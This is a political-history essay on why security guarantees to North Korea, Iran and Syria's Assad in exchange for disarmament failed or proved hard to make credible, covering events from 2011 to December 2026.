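On 22 March 2011, three days after Western aircraft began bombing Qaddafi's forces, a North Korean foreign ministry spokesman called Libya's disarmament "a mode of aggression". He said the Americans had used sweet words about guaranteed security and better relations to get Qaddafi to disarm, and had then attacked him. He concluded that a country could keep the peace only through its own strength.

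The statement described the offer of a security guarantee as a trick, rather than accusing Washington of breaking one. On that view, a better-worded offer could only be a more skilful deception. North Korea had already tested two nuclear bombs before the war in Libya, so the war cannot explain why it built them, but it did make keeping them much easier to justify. After the fourth test, in January 2016, state media pointed to Saddam Hussein and Qaddafi as rulers who had given up their nuclear programmes and been destroyed.

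John Bolton, Trump's new national security adviser, chose a very poor precedent in April 2018 when he told interviewers that he had the "Libya model" of 2003 and 2004 in mind for the coming summit with Kim Jong Un, who had succeeded his father in December 2011. Bolton was referring to the speed of Libya's disarmament, in which the equipment was flown to Tennessee before most of the rewards arrived. On 16 May North Korea's vice foreign minister, Kim Kye Gwan, answered that Bolton was trying to impose the fate of Libya or Iraq on his country. He also called it absurd to compare a nuclear-armed state with Libya, which had barely begun developing nuclear weapons. He had a fair point about bargaining power, because Qaddafi had traded away a failing project, while Kim Jong Un was being asked to give up a finished arsenal.

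Trump disowned Bolton's remark the next day and went further than any earlier American president in promising a North Korean leader's safety. If there was a deal, he said, Kim would be "running his country", which would be rich, and would have strong protection. He then said that the United States had decimated Libya and would probably do the same to North Korea if there was no deal. His answer illustrates Pauly's assurance dilemma, because Trump was asking Kim to trust his promise of safety while reminding him how easily the United States could withdraw it. Vice President Mike Pence repeated the threat, a North Korean diplomat insulted Pence, and Trump cancelled the summit, then revived it about a week later.

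### Singapore and Hanoi

In Singapore on 12 June 2018, Trump suspended large military exercises with South Korea, which he called expensive and provocative. Kim had already stopped nuclear and long-range missile tests and blown up the tunnels at his test site, and he soon returned the remains of some American soldiers. Each side could reverse most of its steps within a few months.

The statement did not define denuclearisation or give an order of events. The Americans wanted a list of weapons and sites first. The North Koreans saw this as a target list and wanted an end to the war and to sanctions before providing it. In July they called the American demands gangster-like.

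In a speech at Stanford in January 2019, Stephen Biegun, the American envoy, tried to address the regime's fear directly. He said that Trump was ready to end the Korean War, that the United States would not invade, and that it was "not seeking to topple the North Korean regime". For the second summit, in Hanoi that February, American officials had prepared a declaration ending the war and an exchange of liaison offices.

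Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon. In exchange, he wanted the UN to lift the parts of five resolutions that hurt the civilian economy. Those resolutions, passed in 2016 and 2017, contained nearly all the sanctions that mattered, so Trump was nearly right when he said that Kim wanted everything lifted. The Americans knew of enrichment sites outside Yongbyon and wanted those dismantled too. Trump also handed Kim a paper that, according to a Reuters report a month later, called for him to transfer his nuclear weapons and bomb fuel to the United States, a return to Bolton's Libya model. Trump and Kim left without a deal.

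At a midnight press conference, North Korea's foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, explained why Kim had asked for sanctions relief. He said security guarantees mattered more to his country, but it had asked for sanctions relief because it judged that military measures would be harder for the Americans to take. If Ri was telling the truth, Kim thought a credible guarantee was out of reach and had stopped asking for one. But Kim may have wanted the money more, and Ri may have been trying to make the request sound modest.

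### Promises pocketed or never made

Bruce Klingner, a former CIA analyst who spent years at the Heritage Foundation, has long argued that Washington has already tried assurances, under presidents of both parties, and that North Korea took the oil, food and summits while its arsenal grew. Much of the record supports him. The North bought centrifuges during the freeze of the 1990s and was apparently helping Syria while it negotiated the 2005 statement. In February 2012 it agreed to stop missile tests in return for food aid, and within weeks it announced a satellite launch on a rocket that used the same technology as its missiles. At Hanoi, the first time an American president bargained over specifics with a Kim, the North Koreans talked about sanctions, whereas Qaddafi's envoys had asked about regime change at almost every meeting.

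Others think Washington never made a promise worth having. Siegfried Hecker, an American nuclear scientist who visited Yongbyon several times, argues in *Hinge Points* (2023) that American governments repeatedly threw away chances to limit the programme, beginning with the decision to abandon the Agreed Framework. *The Case for Another Donald Trump-North Korea Summit* (Carpenter 2026) blames hawks in both American parties for the failure of the 2018 and 2019 talks. The Senate never voted on any of the assurances, and the two countries never exchanged ambassadors. North Korea asked for something more binding in 2002 and 2003, but Bush refused. His "axis of evil" speech had already shown that an unratified statement of intent could be short-lived.

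Klingner's view is too simple for the years before 2002. If Pyongyang had only been collecting benefits, it would not have left the plutonium alone for eight years while the reactors it was promised were not delivered. His argument is stronger from 2006, because every successful test made the arsenal more useful to the Kims and harder to give up.

It is also unclear what would have made a promise credible. Two-thirds of the Senate would have had to approve a treaty, and a later president could still have withdrawn from it. A month before the Singapore summit, Trump had withdrawn from his predecessor's nuclear deal with Iran. Most of the missed chances Hecker describes were chances to freeze or slow the programme, which required far less trust than disarmament. So both camps may be right. Washington never offered a guarantee strong enough to persuade a careful ruler to disarm, and it probably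 could not have done so.

### Dangers inside the country

An American promise not to invade would not protect Kim from his own officials and people, the threats that have brought down most dictators. He had his uncle, Jang Song Thaek, executed in 2013. His half-brother Kim Jong Nam, who had lived for years under Chinese protection, died in 2017 after two women smeared a nerve agent on his face at a Malaysian airport. South Korea and the United States blamed Pyongyang.

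South Korea makes the problem worse than it was in Libya or Cuba, because the South is far richer and freer, shares the North's language, and claims the whole peninsula in its constitution. East Germany's rulers lost their state within a year once their people could compare the two Germanys and leave, and some went on trial. A 2020 North Korean law allows the death penalty for distributing South Korean films and music. At the end of 2023, Kim gave up the goal of reunification and declared the South a hostile state.

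The United States cannot remove the threat that South Korea's example poses to the North's government. South Korea can promise not to exploit that example, and President Lee Jae Myung said in August 2025 that he respected the North's system and would not seek to absorb it. But Lee can serve only one term, so Kim and his successors would have to trust later South Korean presidents to keep to that policy.

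If soldiers mutinied in a disarmed North Korea and fighting spread, refugees would head for China and the South, South Korean voters would demand that their government help, and American commanders would want to secure any remaining chemical weapons. The United States and South Korea have long had plans for a collapse in the North. A promise to stay out would be even harder to keep than it would have been in Libya, where Qaddafi never received one. Nuclear weapons can make foreign armies hesitate to intervene, even though Kim cannot use them to stop the mutiny itself.

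The usual side payments carry some of the same risk, because foreign trade and investment bring in foreigners and their news. In 2018 Trump talked about the hotels and condominiums that could be built on North Korea's beaches. Kim opened a huge beach resort in 2025, but as an enclave that his police can fence off. He has more use for money he controls than for the open economy that Americans usually describe to him as the reward.

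All this makes disarmament in return for a promise close to hopeless, but it does not rule out smaller deals. A pause in missile tests, for example, would not let in South Korean television or weaken Kim's hold on the army.

### The bomb, Russia and China

Kim has meanwhile arranged his own protection. A law of September 2022 orders an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of his nuclear forces, which in practice means an attack on him. The law addresses the same danger as a promise not to remove him, but no foreign government can repeal it, and Kim does not need to trust the Americans for it to work. It does depend on his officers carrying out the order after he is dead.

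In June 2024 Kim Jong Un signed a treaty with Vladimir Putin. If either country is in a state of war after an armed invasion, the other must give military and other help "with all means in its possession" and without delay. Article 4 qualifies this by referring to the UN Charter and both countries' own laws, which leaves Moscow some room to decide what help means. Within months, Kim sent thousands of soldiers to fight for Russia. He could therefore expect something in return, and he had seen that the treaty could lead to real military help, at least when Russia needed it.

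Kim's treaty with Russia gives him the positive assurance he could never have had from Washington, but it covers only invasion, not revolt. Lukashenko's treaty with Russia, signed six months later, also protects Belarus's constitutional order. Kim either did not ask for such a clause or did not want to give Russian troops a legal reason to enter his capital. The war in Ukraine will end at some point, and Russia will then need North Korean shells and soldiers less.

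China's protection is older and more ambiguous. A 1961 treaty commits Beijing to defend the North, but Chinese officials have rarely been eager to discuss it. Trade matters more from day to day. China has long accounted for over nine-tenths of the North's recorded trade, and Russia now supplies oil, food and cash as well. In 2024 Russia also vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions. *Ball in N. Korea's court after Trump's summit overture, experts say* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes Shin Beom-chul of the Sejong Institute, who says that Kim came to the table in 2018 because sanctions were "strangling" the North's economy, and that this pressure has gone. *Why Trump should still talk to North Korea* (O'Connor, 2026) describes something of an economic boom.

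Beijing also says less about the weapons than it used to. Xi Jinping visited Pyongyang in June 2026, a month after meeting Trump in Beijing. Hours after Xi's talks with Kim, the State Department repeated that Xi and Trump had reaffirmed the goal of denuclearising North Korea. The Korea Times' *US State Dep't repeats Trump, Xi's shared goal of denuclearizing N. Korea* (2026) found no report that Xi had raised the subject with Kim.

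Kim now has partial guarantees from his own weapons, Russia and China, and no single foreign leader can cancel all three. An American guarantee would add less than it would have in 1994, when his grandfather had just lost the Soviet Union as an ally.

### Kim's terms in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Kim told his parliament that he had good memories of Trump and would consider talks if Washington gave up its demand for denuclearisation and sought "genuine peaceful coexistence". Trump, on his way to Asia that October, called North Korea "sort of a nuclear power" and said he would love to meet Kim. Pyongyang tested missiles and sent its foreign minister to Moscow, and on 1 November a vice foreign minister called denuclearisation a "pipedream", as 38 North recounts in *North Korea Resumes Criticism of the US While Moderating Rhetoric* (2026).

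The American capture of Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 gave Kim a more recent lesson than Libya. Maduro had no nuclear weapons to give up, but American soldiers had shown that they could seize a head of state in his own capital. North Korea fired a missile soon afterwards, and some analysts speculated about a link, according to Egypt Independent.

In a speech at a party congress in February, Kim asked for more. Washington would have to respect the North's constitution, which enshrines its nuclear status, and end its "hostile policy". 38 North's *A Door Ajar, a High Bar* (2026) notes that dropping a demand is easier than showing respect, and that "hostile policy" could mean almost anything. Kim could therefore accept an offer he liked and call any other hostile. In the same speech he dashed hopes of better relations with South Korea, as Davenport (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi Said Committed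 to North Korea Denuclearization*. If he fears the South's example, he has an obvious reason to want peace with the United States but not with South Korea.

By this time Trump had mostly stopped mentioning denuclearisation in public, though his officials still did. In June Lee said Trump had agreed to consider halting the North's programmes first and leaving disarmament for later, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea's Lee says Trump open to considering phased approach* (2026). In August Trump cut back the annual exercise with South Korea. Kim's sister, Kim Yo Jong, replied that he would not get the "desired answer" by presenting this as good faith, and the North launched short-range missiles the next day. The Korea Times' *State Dept. reaffirms US commitment to 'complete' denuclearization of N. Korea* (2026) reports that a week later the State Department confirmed its goal was still "complete"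 denuclearisation.

She issued two more statements on 3 and 4 November, around the American midterm elections. In the first she rejected the FBI's finding that North Korea had stolen more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In the second she complained that the United States, Japan and South Korea had just recommitted to the North's complete denuclearisation. She said that dialogue was one of the choices for peace but "not surely equated with national interests for us", and that an end to the hostile policy was the key to everything else. The Korea Times' *N. Korea says dialogue with US option but not must* (2026) has the fullest quotations. The South Korean newspaper *Financial News* noted that she had not stressed recognition as a nuclear state and took this as a possible opening, though she may have thought that "hostile policy" already covered it.

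### A smaller bargain

Trump toured Asia in mid-November without seeing Kim Jong Un, and blamed "too many meetings", according to Jooheon Kim's *Trump wraps up Asia trip without meeting North Korean leader* (2026). On 21 November *The Wall Street Journal* reported that his administration had tried hard to arrange a summit. According to summaries of the report in The Korea Times' *Was Seoul in the dark over Trump-Kim summit bid?* (2026) and on the Korean site iNews24, officials discussed a declaration ending the Korean War, liaison offices, and a statement that would neither recognise North Korea as a nuclear power nor demand that it disarm. In return, Kim Jong Un would limit nuclear and missile tests. The North set conditions that Washington could not accept and that nobody has made public.

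According to the same report, White House officials had an envelope from Trump handed to a North Korean diplomat on a Manhattan street. The diplomat later threw it down, unopened, in front of an American representative at a UN meeting. An administration official denied any push for a summit, and the White House said its position on denuclearisation had not changed.

If the report is accurate, the officials were considering a bargain that differed from the four earlier ones because it would let Kim keep his arsenal and require little trust from him. In the opening section's illustration, a ruler with a 90% chance of survival could disarm only if the risk of betrayal was below about 9%. Suppose instead that he only stops testing, which raises his chance of survival to 93% if the deal holds and lowers it to 89% if it fails. He could then accept a risk of betrayal of up to 75%.

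Joseph DeTrani, a former American intelligence official, told O'Connor that Kim would meet Trump again if the president did not emphasise complete disarmament, and that the aim should be a freeze in return for sanctions relief. Moon Chung-in, a South Korean scholar, also wants arms control first, in Bahk's *Denuclearization can no longer be on agenda for US-NK talks* (2026). Such a deal would reduce the danger more than repeating a demand Kim has refused for years. But it would leave some 60 warheads in place, and other governments would learn that a country can outlast sanctions and keep the bomb. South Korea has the most to lose. One of its officials said before the Shenzhen summit in November that it would reject talks that only froze production and left the North with its existing weapons. Seoul could therefore obstruct a deal, although Lee has proposed starting with a halt.

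Kim may not want even this much. On 25 November he toured two plants that make nuclear material and called his arsenal "an irreversible reality", according to the Associated Press (Kim and Kim 2026, *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons*). The Russian newspaper *Vedomosti* reported that Kim would treat denial of the North's nuclear status as a declaration of war. From 1 to 3 December he was in China on a state visit. On 4 December Trump said again that he might meet Kim, and South Korea's ambassador in Washington said talks were still possible. *Kim-Trump talks remain possible, top envoy to US says* (Park 2026) notes that Pyongyang had not replied.

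## Iran, 2015 to 2026: nuclear deals and the demand for a promise of no attack

Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions, and the United States left the deal three years later. Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025 and again from 28 February 2026, both times while American and Iranian diplomats were negotiating. The second attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. For two decades Iran had stayed within reach of a bomb without building one. Its surviving leaders now want a promise that nobody will attack them again, which the 2015 deal did not contain.

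### What the 2015 deal exchanged

Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. It also agreed that for fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% used in weapons, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. In January 2016 the UN, the European Union and the United States lifted their sanctions over the nuclear programme, but American sanctions over terrorism, missiles and human rights stayed in place.

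The deal contained no promise not to attack Iran or overthrow its government. The closest provision was an American and European promise not to adopt policies meant to stop trade with Iran from returning to normal.

American officials gave the political reassurance separately. President Obama wrote privately to Khamenei, and in September 2013 he told the UN General Assembly that "we are not seeking regime change". William Burns, who had given Qaddafi's envoys the same message about a dozen years earlier, led secret talks with the Iranians that year. The Americans also dropped their demand that Iran stop all uranium enrichment, a concession that a government trying to topple the regime would have been unlikely to make.

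Obama used two of the remedies Pauly recommends. He tied the nuclear demands to the nuclear sanctions and left Iran's missiles and allied militias for later. He also restrained a possible spoiler in January 2014 by threatening to veto a new sanctions bill in Congress. Khamenei, who had already pointed to Qaddafi as a man who disarmed and was then bombed, remained suspicious. Iran kept thousands of centrifuges and stated on record that it would treat new sanctions as grounds to stop complying. As in Spaniel's model, it could restart its programme if the other side cheated.

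### Why no president could promise to stay in

Forty-seven Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in March 2015 that the next president could revoke a deal with Obama "with the stroke of a pen". President Trump did so on 8 May 2018. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) points out that he withdrew even though Iran was complying. His new sanctions also threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran, so the European governments that stayed in the deal could do little to preserve its benefits. Iran waited a year, then began to exceed the deal's limits in stages. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%.

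When President Biden tried to revive the deal in 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that the United States would not leave again under a later president. Biden's officials replied, correctly, that he could not give one, whatever his intentions. The 2015 deal was an unsigned political commitment, which a president can drop at will. A treaty would have needed 67 votes in the Senate, where Biden's party held 50 seats.

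A treaty would not have solved the problem either. President Carter ended the American defence treaty with Taiwan at the close of 1979 without asking the Senate, and the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit by members of Congress who objected. George W. Bush left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. Congress could have repealed the sanctions, but a later Congress could have passed them again.

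The length of the deal made this worse. Its main limits on enrichment were due to last fifteen years, which would include four American presidential elections. If, for illustration, each election had a 20% chance of producing a president who would withdraw, the chance of the deal lasting through all four would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Khamenei had ruled since 1989 and could expect to deal with several more presidents, none of whom could bind the next.

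Iran therefore looked for protection that did not depend on a future president's promise. In the talks of 2021 and 2022, it wanted to store its advanced centrifuges in Iran instead of destroying them, so that it could restart quickly if the United States left the deal again. The talks stalled in the autumn of 2022 over this and other disputes.

### The attacks of June 2025

Trump returned to office in 2025 and opened new talks that April. By mid-May Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which has no convincing civilian use and can be brought to weapons grade with little further work. On 12 June the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, declared that Iran was breaching its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, two days before the planned sixth round of talks. On 22 June American bombers struck the nuclear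 sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The fighting stopped after twelve days.

During the war Trump wrote that the United States knew where Khamenei was hiding but would not kill him, "at least not for now". This offered Khamenei little reassurance, because it left open the possibility of killing him later. Vice President JD Vance said Washington did not want regime change, but shortly afterwards Trump asked online why there shouldn't be one.

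The strikes halted enrichment, but the Arms Control Association notes that key materials and technology survived. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA and kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. That September, Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the 2015 deal to restore UN sanctions. Iran had lost both most of its working programme and the benefits it had received for limiting it.

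Iran's ability to restart its nuclear programme did not protect it, because in Spaniel's model such an ability protects a state only while its rival cannot credibly threaten a preventive war. In 2015 an attack would have exposed Israel to rockets from Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and to Iran's own missiles. By 2025 Israel had crippled Hezbollah and destroyed much of Iran's air defence. Iran had exceeded the deal's enrichment limits to punish the United States for withdrawing, but by then the resulting stockpile mostly gave Iran's enemies a reason to attack.

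### The killing of Khamenei and the talk of regime change

Mass protests broke out in Iran on 28 December 2025, and security forces violently suppressed them in January. American and Iranian negotiators began meeting again on 6 February. A week later Trump said regime change would be "the best thing that could happen". The *New York Times* later reported that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had told Trump on 11 February that the regime was ready to fall. The CIA's director called the plan "farcical".

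The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February and killed Khamenei. When Trump announced the operation, he told the Iranian public, "When we are finished, take over your government." Netanyahu also urged Iranians to overthrow their rulers. On 17 March Israel killed Ali Larijani, the head of the national security council, who had taken part in the negotiations with Washington.

No uprising followed. Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026) records that Khamenei's son Mojtaba replaced him, so the regime outlived its ruler. American officials then described their aim differently. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the aim had never had anything to do with the leadership. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, said this was not a regime-change war but that the regime "sure did change". Trump argued that killing so many leaders already amounted to regime change,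 but by mid-June he was saying he had never cared about regime change.

Mojtaba Khamenei could find an American statement to support almost any view of what Washington wanted. The reassuring statements would have been hard for him to believe anyway, because they came from the government that had just helped kill his father.

### The Islamabad memorandum

In March Iran answered an American peace proposal with five points of its own, including guarantees against future American and Israeli attacks. Pakistan arranged a ceasefire on 8 April and mediated the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding in June.

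Accounts differ on when and where the two presidents signed the memorandum. Davenport (2026), in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, reports that Trump signed in Versailles and Masoud Pezeshkian in Tehran on 17 June. bne IntelliNews' *Iran, US sign Islamabad MoU on ceasefire, sanctions relief and Hormuz shipping* (2026) places the signing in Islamabad on 18 June. The copy in NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) leaves the date blank. The 17th is more likely, because Davenport's account is more specific and NPR also reports that the presidents signed that Wednesday. The confusion may come from the 60-day period for negotiating a final deal, which Vance said began on the 18th, according to Dawn's *The ‘Islamabad MoU’ raising hopes for peace in Mideast* (2026).

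Nine of the fourteen paragraphs deal with attack, interference or money.

| Paragraph | Undertaking | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both countries "and their allies" end the war; the two will start no new one and neither threaten nor use force against each other | On signature |
| 2 | Each respects the other's sovereignty and stays out of its internal affairs | On signature |
| 4 | The United States lifts its naval blockade, and later withdraws its forces from Iran's vicinity | Within 30 days of signature; within 30 days of a final deal |
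| 6 | The United States and regional partners draw up a plan of at least $300 billion to rebuild Iran | Details in the final deal |
| 7 | The United States ends all sanctions | On a schedule in the final deal |
| 9 | The United States adds no sanctions or forces; Iran leaves its nuclear programme as it is | Until the final deal |
| 10 | The United States waives sanctions on Iranian oil exports | On signature |
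| 11 | The United States releases Iran's frozen funds | On implementation, by procedures still to negotiate |
| 14 | A binding UN Security Council resolution endorses the final deal | With the final deal |

In 2015 Iran had received nothing like the first two paragraphs, which went further than Kennedy's offer over Cuba or the 2005 statement on North Korea. The United States promised not to begin any military operation or threaten one. The ban on interference also covered foreign support for an uprising, the danger that had worried Qaddafi. The text does not mention the supreme leader or promise to protect him from his own people, but a guarantor could not have bombed him or armed his opponents without violating those paragraphs.

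The money could also help keep the regime in power. Under paragraph 11, Iran's central bank could use the released funds to pay any recipient it chose. Lincy and Caves (2026), in *The U.S.-Iran MoU*, estimate the funds at tens of billions of dollars and note that recipients could include blacklisted missile and drone makers. They add that the relief eased some of the economic pressure behind the recent protests. Paragraph 11 would also have let the rulers pay the men who guard them. The $300 billion was less certain, since Washington had promised to develop a plan with its partners and did not say who would pay.

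Iran would have given up very little at first. It repeated its old promise not to build nuclear weapons, and the two sides agreed that it would at least dilute its enriched uranium under a final deal. Under paragraph 13, talks on the nuclear terms would begin only once both sides had started to carry out the measures on the ceasefire, the blockade, shipping, oil and frozen funds. Libya had shipped out its equipment first and then waited for its rewards. Iran reversed that order and kept uranium that Lincy and Caves think could fuel 10 to 15 weapons after further enrichment. They call the arrangement lopsided, and for Washington it was. But Iran had good reason to insist on receiving benefits first, because the United States had withdrawn from an earlier deal.

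Enforcement was the weakest part. Paragraph 12 provided for an "executive mechanism" to monitor compliance but did not specify who would run it or what would follow a breach. The Security Council resolution would not have helped much, because the United States could veto any action against itself. Trump had also left the 2015 deal even though the Council had endorsed it.

Both sides signed the memorandum on behalf of their allies as well, but Netanyahu said Israel was not bound by it and kept Israeli troops in southern Lebanon. Iran left itself room to retreat. Mojtaba Khamenei announced he had allowed the signing despite holding a "different view" of what the text should contain.

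### Three weeks of non-aggression

Washington delivered some of the benefits quickly. It lifted the blockade and licensed Iranian oil sales until 21 August, according to the Institute of Geoeconomics' *The Iran-U.S. MOU Offers a Reprieve, but Not Relief*. But Trump soon threatened to resume the attacks if the talks failed, although paragraph 1 prohibited threats as well as force.

On 25 June Iran struck a Singapore-flagged container ship in the Strait of Hormuz for following a route set by the UN and Oman instead of the one Iran had designated. American and Iranian forces then exchanged strikes. Iran had promised its best efforts to secure safe passage for merchant ships, so it could not easily claim to be blameless. Its officials say that the United States had already broken the agreement within 48 hours, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran talks hit impasse as MoU's 60-day deadline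 expires*. On 7 July Trump declared the agreement "over", and heavier fighting resumed the next day.

The 60 days ran out on 17 August with no final deal. Davenport (2026) concludes in *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran* that both sides had violated the ceasefire and that their indirect contacts had barely touched on nuclear questions. Trump said that the naval blockade was in full force and announced what he called "Economic Warfare". On 1 September, after new American strikes, he again urged Iranians to "rise up and fight" their government, eleven weeks after signing a pledge not to interfere in Iran's internal affairs.

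Contacts continued through the autumn. Iran proposed reopening the strait and beginning nuclear talks, and called the American reply "inadequate", according to the Arms Control Association's *Country Resources*. After the Republicans lost heavily in the November midterms, Trump suggested that diplomacy might avert another round of fighting, Salem (2026) reported in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*.

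By 1 December he had changed his position again. Benari (2026), in *Trump*, quotes him as saying that the United States was "not looking for an agreement in any way, shape, or form". He added that he was not aiming to replace Iran's leaders but would not object if it happened. He had also suggested that attacks could resume in January. Mohsen Rezaei, who now heads Iran's national security council, threatened in return to strike American data centres in the Middle East.

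In early December the American blockade was still in place and the strait was almost empty. An Iranian naval commander said five or six vessels were passing through each day, compared with more than 3,600 a month before the war, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026).

### What Tehran wants now

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in Doha on 5 December that his government wanted to end the war permanently and create conditions that would prevent further attacks. He called the June memorandum an "available basis" for talks. The next day Iran's official news agency quoted him as saying that Iran did not trust the United States. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) reports that Washington could earn that trust by meeting seven Iranian demands, or by first taking smaller steps that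 would allow technical talks about them.

*Without a binding ‘no aggression, no threat’ US guarantee, no war-ending deal* (2026), a commentary from Iran's English-language state broadcaster PressTV, demands a binding and enforceable American commitment not to attack or threaten Iran or its allies. It argues that any deal without one is "merely a lull before another storm".

It is hard to see what such a commitment would look like. Iran already had a written promise in almost those words, and the president who signed it abandoned it himself. A treaty would have the same defects that Biden's officials could not fix in 2022. A promise that also covered Iran's allies would require the United States to restrain Israel in Lebanon, which Trump failed to do in June.

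Iran seems to be relying on its ability to close the strait to punish another breach. Davenport found in September that Iran was consolidating its control there but did not appear to be making a concerted effort to rebuild its nuclear programme. Closing the strait hurts the world economy within days, whereas a bomb would take much longer to build and might provoke another attack before it was ready. But the threat of closure did not prevent the strikes of July and September, and the blockade that the United States imposed in response is ruining Iran's trade.

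### Did restraint or defiance bring the attacks?

Iran's rulers can make a strong case that restraint without a credible guarantee left them exposed. They complied with the 2015 deal, and the United States left it. They negotiated in 2025 and 2026 and were bombed during the talks both times. They stopped short of building a weapon, and Ali Khamenei died in an air strike, while Kim Jong Un, who has nuclear weapons, is invited to summits. In February 2026 Iran's nuclear programme had been mostly idle for eight months, so a sudden advance towards a bomb cannot explain the timing of the attack. Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, has said that Israel had planned to strike in the middle of the year and moved the date forward because of the protests, which suggests that the regime's weakness encouraged the attack.

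Critics of the regime dispute that this was restraint. No civilian programme needed uranium enriched to 60%, and Iran stopped inspectors from doing their work. It armed militias that fought Israel for decades, and in 2024 it twice fired large salvos of missiles at Israel. Its security forces killed protesters on a huge scale just before the second war. Israel, which had never accepted the 2015 deal, had reasons to attack that no American promise would have removed.

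For 2025, the critics have the stronger argument, with one large qualification. Iran's stockpile gave Israel and the United States their main reason to strike, but Iran built it only after Trump withdrew from a deal that limited Iran to 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. If the United States had stayed in, most of the deal's limits would still have been in force in June 2025. For 2026, the regime's account of its vulnerability is more persuasive, although its treatment of its own people helped create the opportunity for an attack.

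Neither reading shows that a non-aggression clause in 2015 would have saved Khamenei. Trump would probably have discarded it in 2018 with the rest of the deal, and Israel would not have signed it. The 2026 memorandum contained such a clause, and it lasted about three weeks.

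## Exile and immunity: promises to the ruler in person

A guarantor can offer exile or immunity from prosecution even to a ruler it wants gone. Russia gave Bashar al-Assad of Syria refuge in December 2024, as his government fell. He had agreed in 2013 to surrender a large stock of chemical weapons, and he then kept power through most of a long civil war.

### Syria's chemical weapons

Assad had been fighting a rebellion since 2011, and in August of that year President Obama had called on him to step aside. On 21 August 2013 Assad's forces fired rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin into Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The US government put the dead at 1,429, though other estimates were lower. Obama had said a year earlier that the use of chemical weapons would cross a "red line", and he now prepared to strike. But the British parliament voted against taking part, and Obama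 asked Congress for approval, which it seemed unlikely to give.

On 9 September a reporter asked the secretary of state, John Kerry, whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry answered that Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but wasn't about to. Russia proposed the idea to Syria within hours, and Syria accepted. Five days later Kerry and his Russian counterpart, Sergei Lavrov, agreed on a plan. Syria joined the treaty that bans chemical weapons and declared about 1,300 tonnes of material. The last of it left the country in June 2014.

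The agreement did not promise that Assad would survive. Security Council Resolution 2118, which put the plan into force, endorsed an earlier call for a transitional government with full executive powers. The CIA had also just begun delivering weapons to the rebels. Assad avoided an air strike, though Obama had described it as limited. He also gained some time, because for nine months Washington and Moscow needed a government in Damascus to pack the chemicals and truck them to the coast. The resolution threatened penalties for cheating, but imposing them would have required another Council vote, which Russia could veto.

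### The attacks that followed

Assad's helicopters began dropping chlorine in April 2014, before the last shipment had left. The treaty bans chlorine as a weapon, but Syria did not have to surrender it because it has many civilian uses. Syria had also kept the means to use sarin. On 30 March 2017 President Trump's ambassador to the UN, Nikki Haley, said removing Assad was no longer an American priority. Five days later a Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun and killed more than 80 people.

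Trump fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase involved, after warning the Russians, who had personnel there. In April 2018 a chlorine attack killed 43 people in Douma, near Damascus, and the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites linked to the chemical programme. Jim Mattis, the American defence secretary, called this a "one-time shot". Trump said in 2020 that he had wanted to kill Assad in 2017 and that Mattis had opposed it.

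By then Assad's main protection was Russia. He had been losing ground in 2015 when Vladimir Putin sent aircraft to support him, and the aircraft and Iranian-backed ground forces together turned the war in his favor. An American campaign to overthrow him would have risked killing Russians. It might also have let jihadists take Damascus, which worried Washington more than Assad did. Russia also used its veto to protect him, and in 2017 it ended the work of the UN-backed investigators who had blamed his air force for the sarin attack. In return Putin had a naval base at Tartus, an airbase near Latakia and a dependent ally.

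Qaddafi had nothing comparable in 2011, when Russia abstained and let the Security Council authorise force against him. This difference explains the two rulers' fates much better than the terms on which they disarmed. The chemical weapons that Assad kept did not deter the Americans. In those two years, the only American strikes on his government's forces that were planned in Washington as punishment were responses to his use of these weapons.

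### The flight to Moscow

Russian help did not save the regime in the end. On 27 November 2024 the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham advanced on Aleppo, and the Syrian army collapsed within twelve days. Russia was fighting in Ukraine, and Israel had crippled Hezbollah, which had supplied many of Assad's best troops. Rebels entered Damascus on 8 December. Assad flew to Moscow from the Russian airbase, and the Kremlin said Putin had personally decided to give him asylum.

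Saving Assad's regime again would have taken an army that Putin could not spare, whereas housing Assad in Moscow required almost nothing of him. Putin also has reasons to keep him there. Other rulers who depend on Putin, such as Lukashenko, will notice how he treats Assad. He has sheltered Ukraine's Viktor Yanukovych since 2014, and he is unlikely to help foreign courts arrest a former president because the International Criminal Court (ICC) issued a warrant for his own arrest in 2023. French judges want Assad over the Ghouta attack. Syria's new government has reportedly asked for him too, and it can use the Russian bases on its territory as leverage. Assad's safety depends on Putin's interests and on how long Putin stays in power.

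### Saddam Hussein's forty-eight hours

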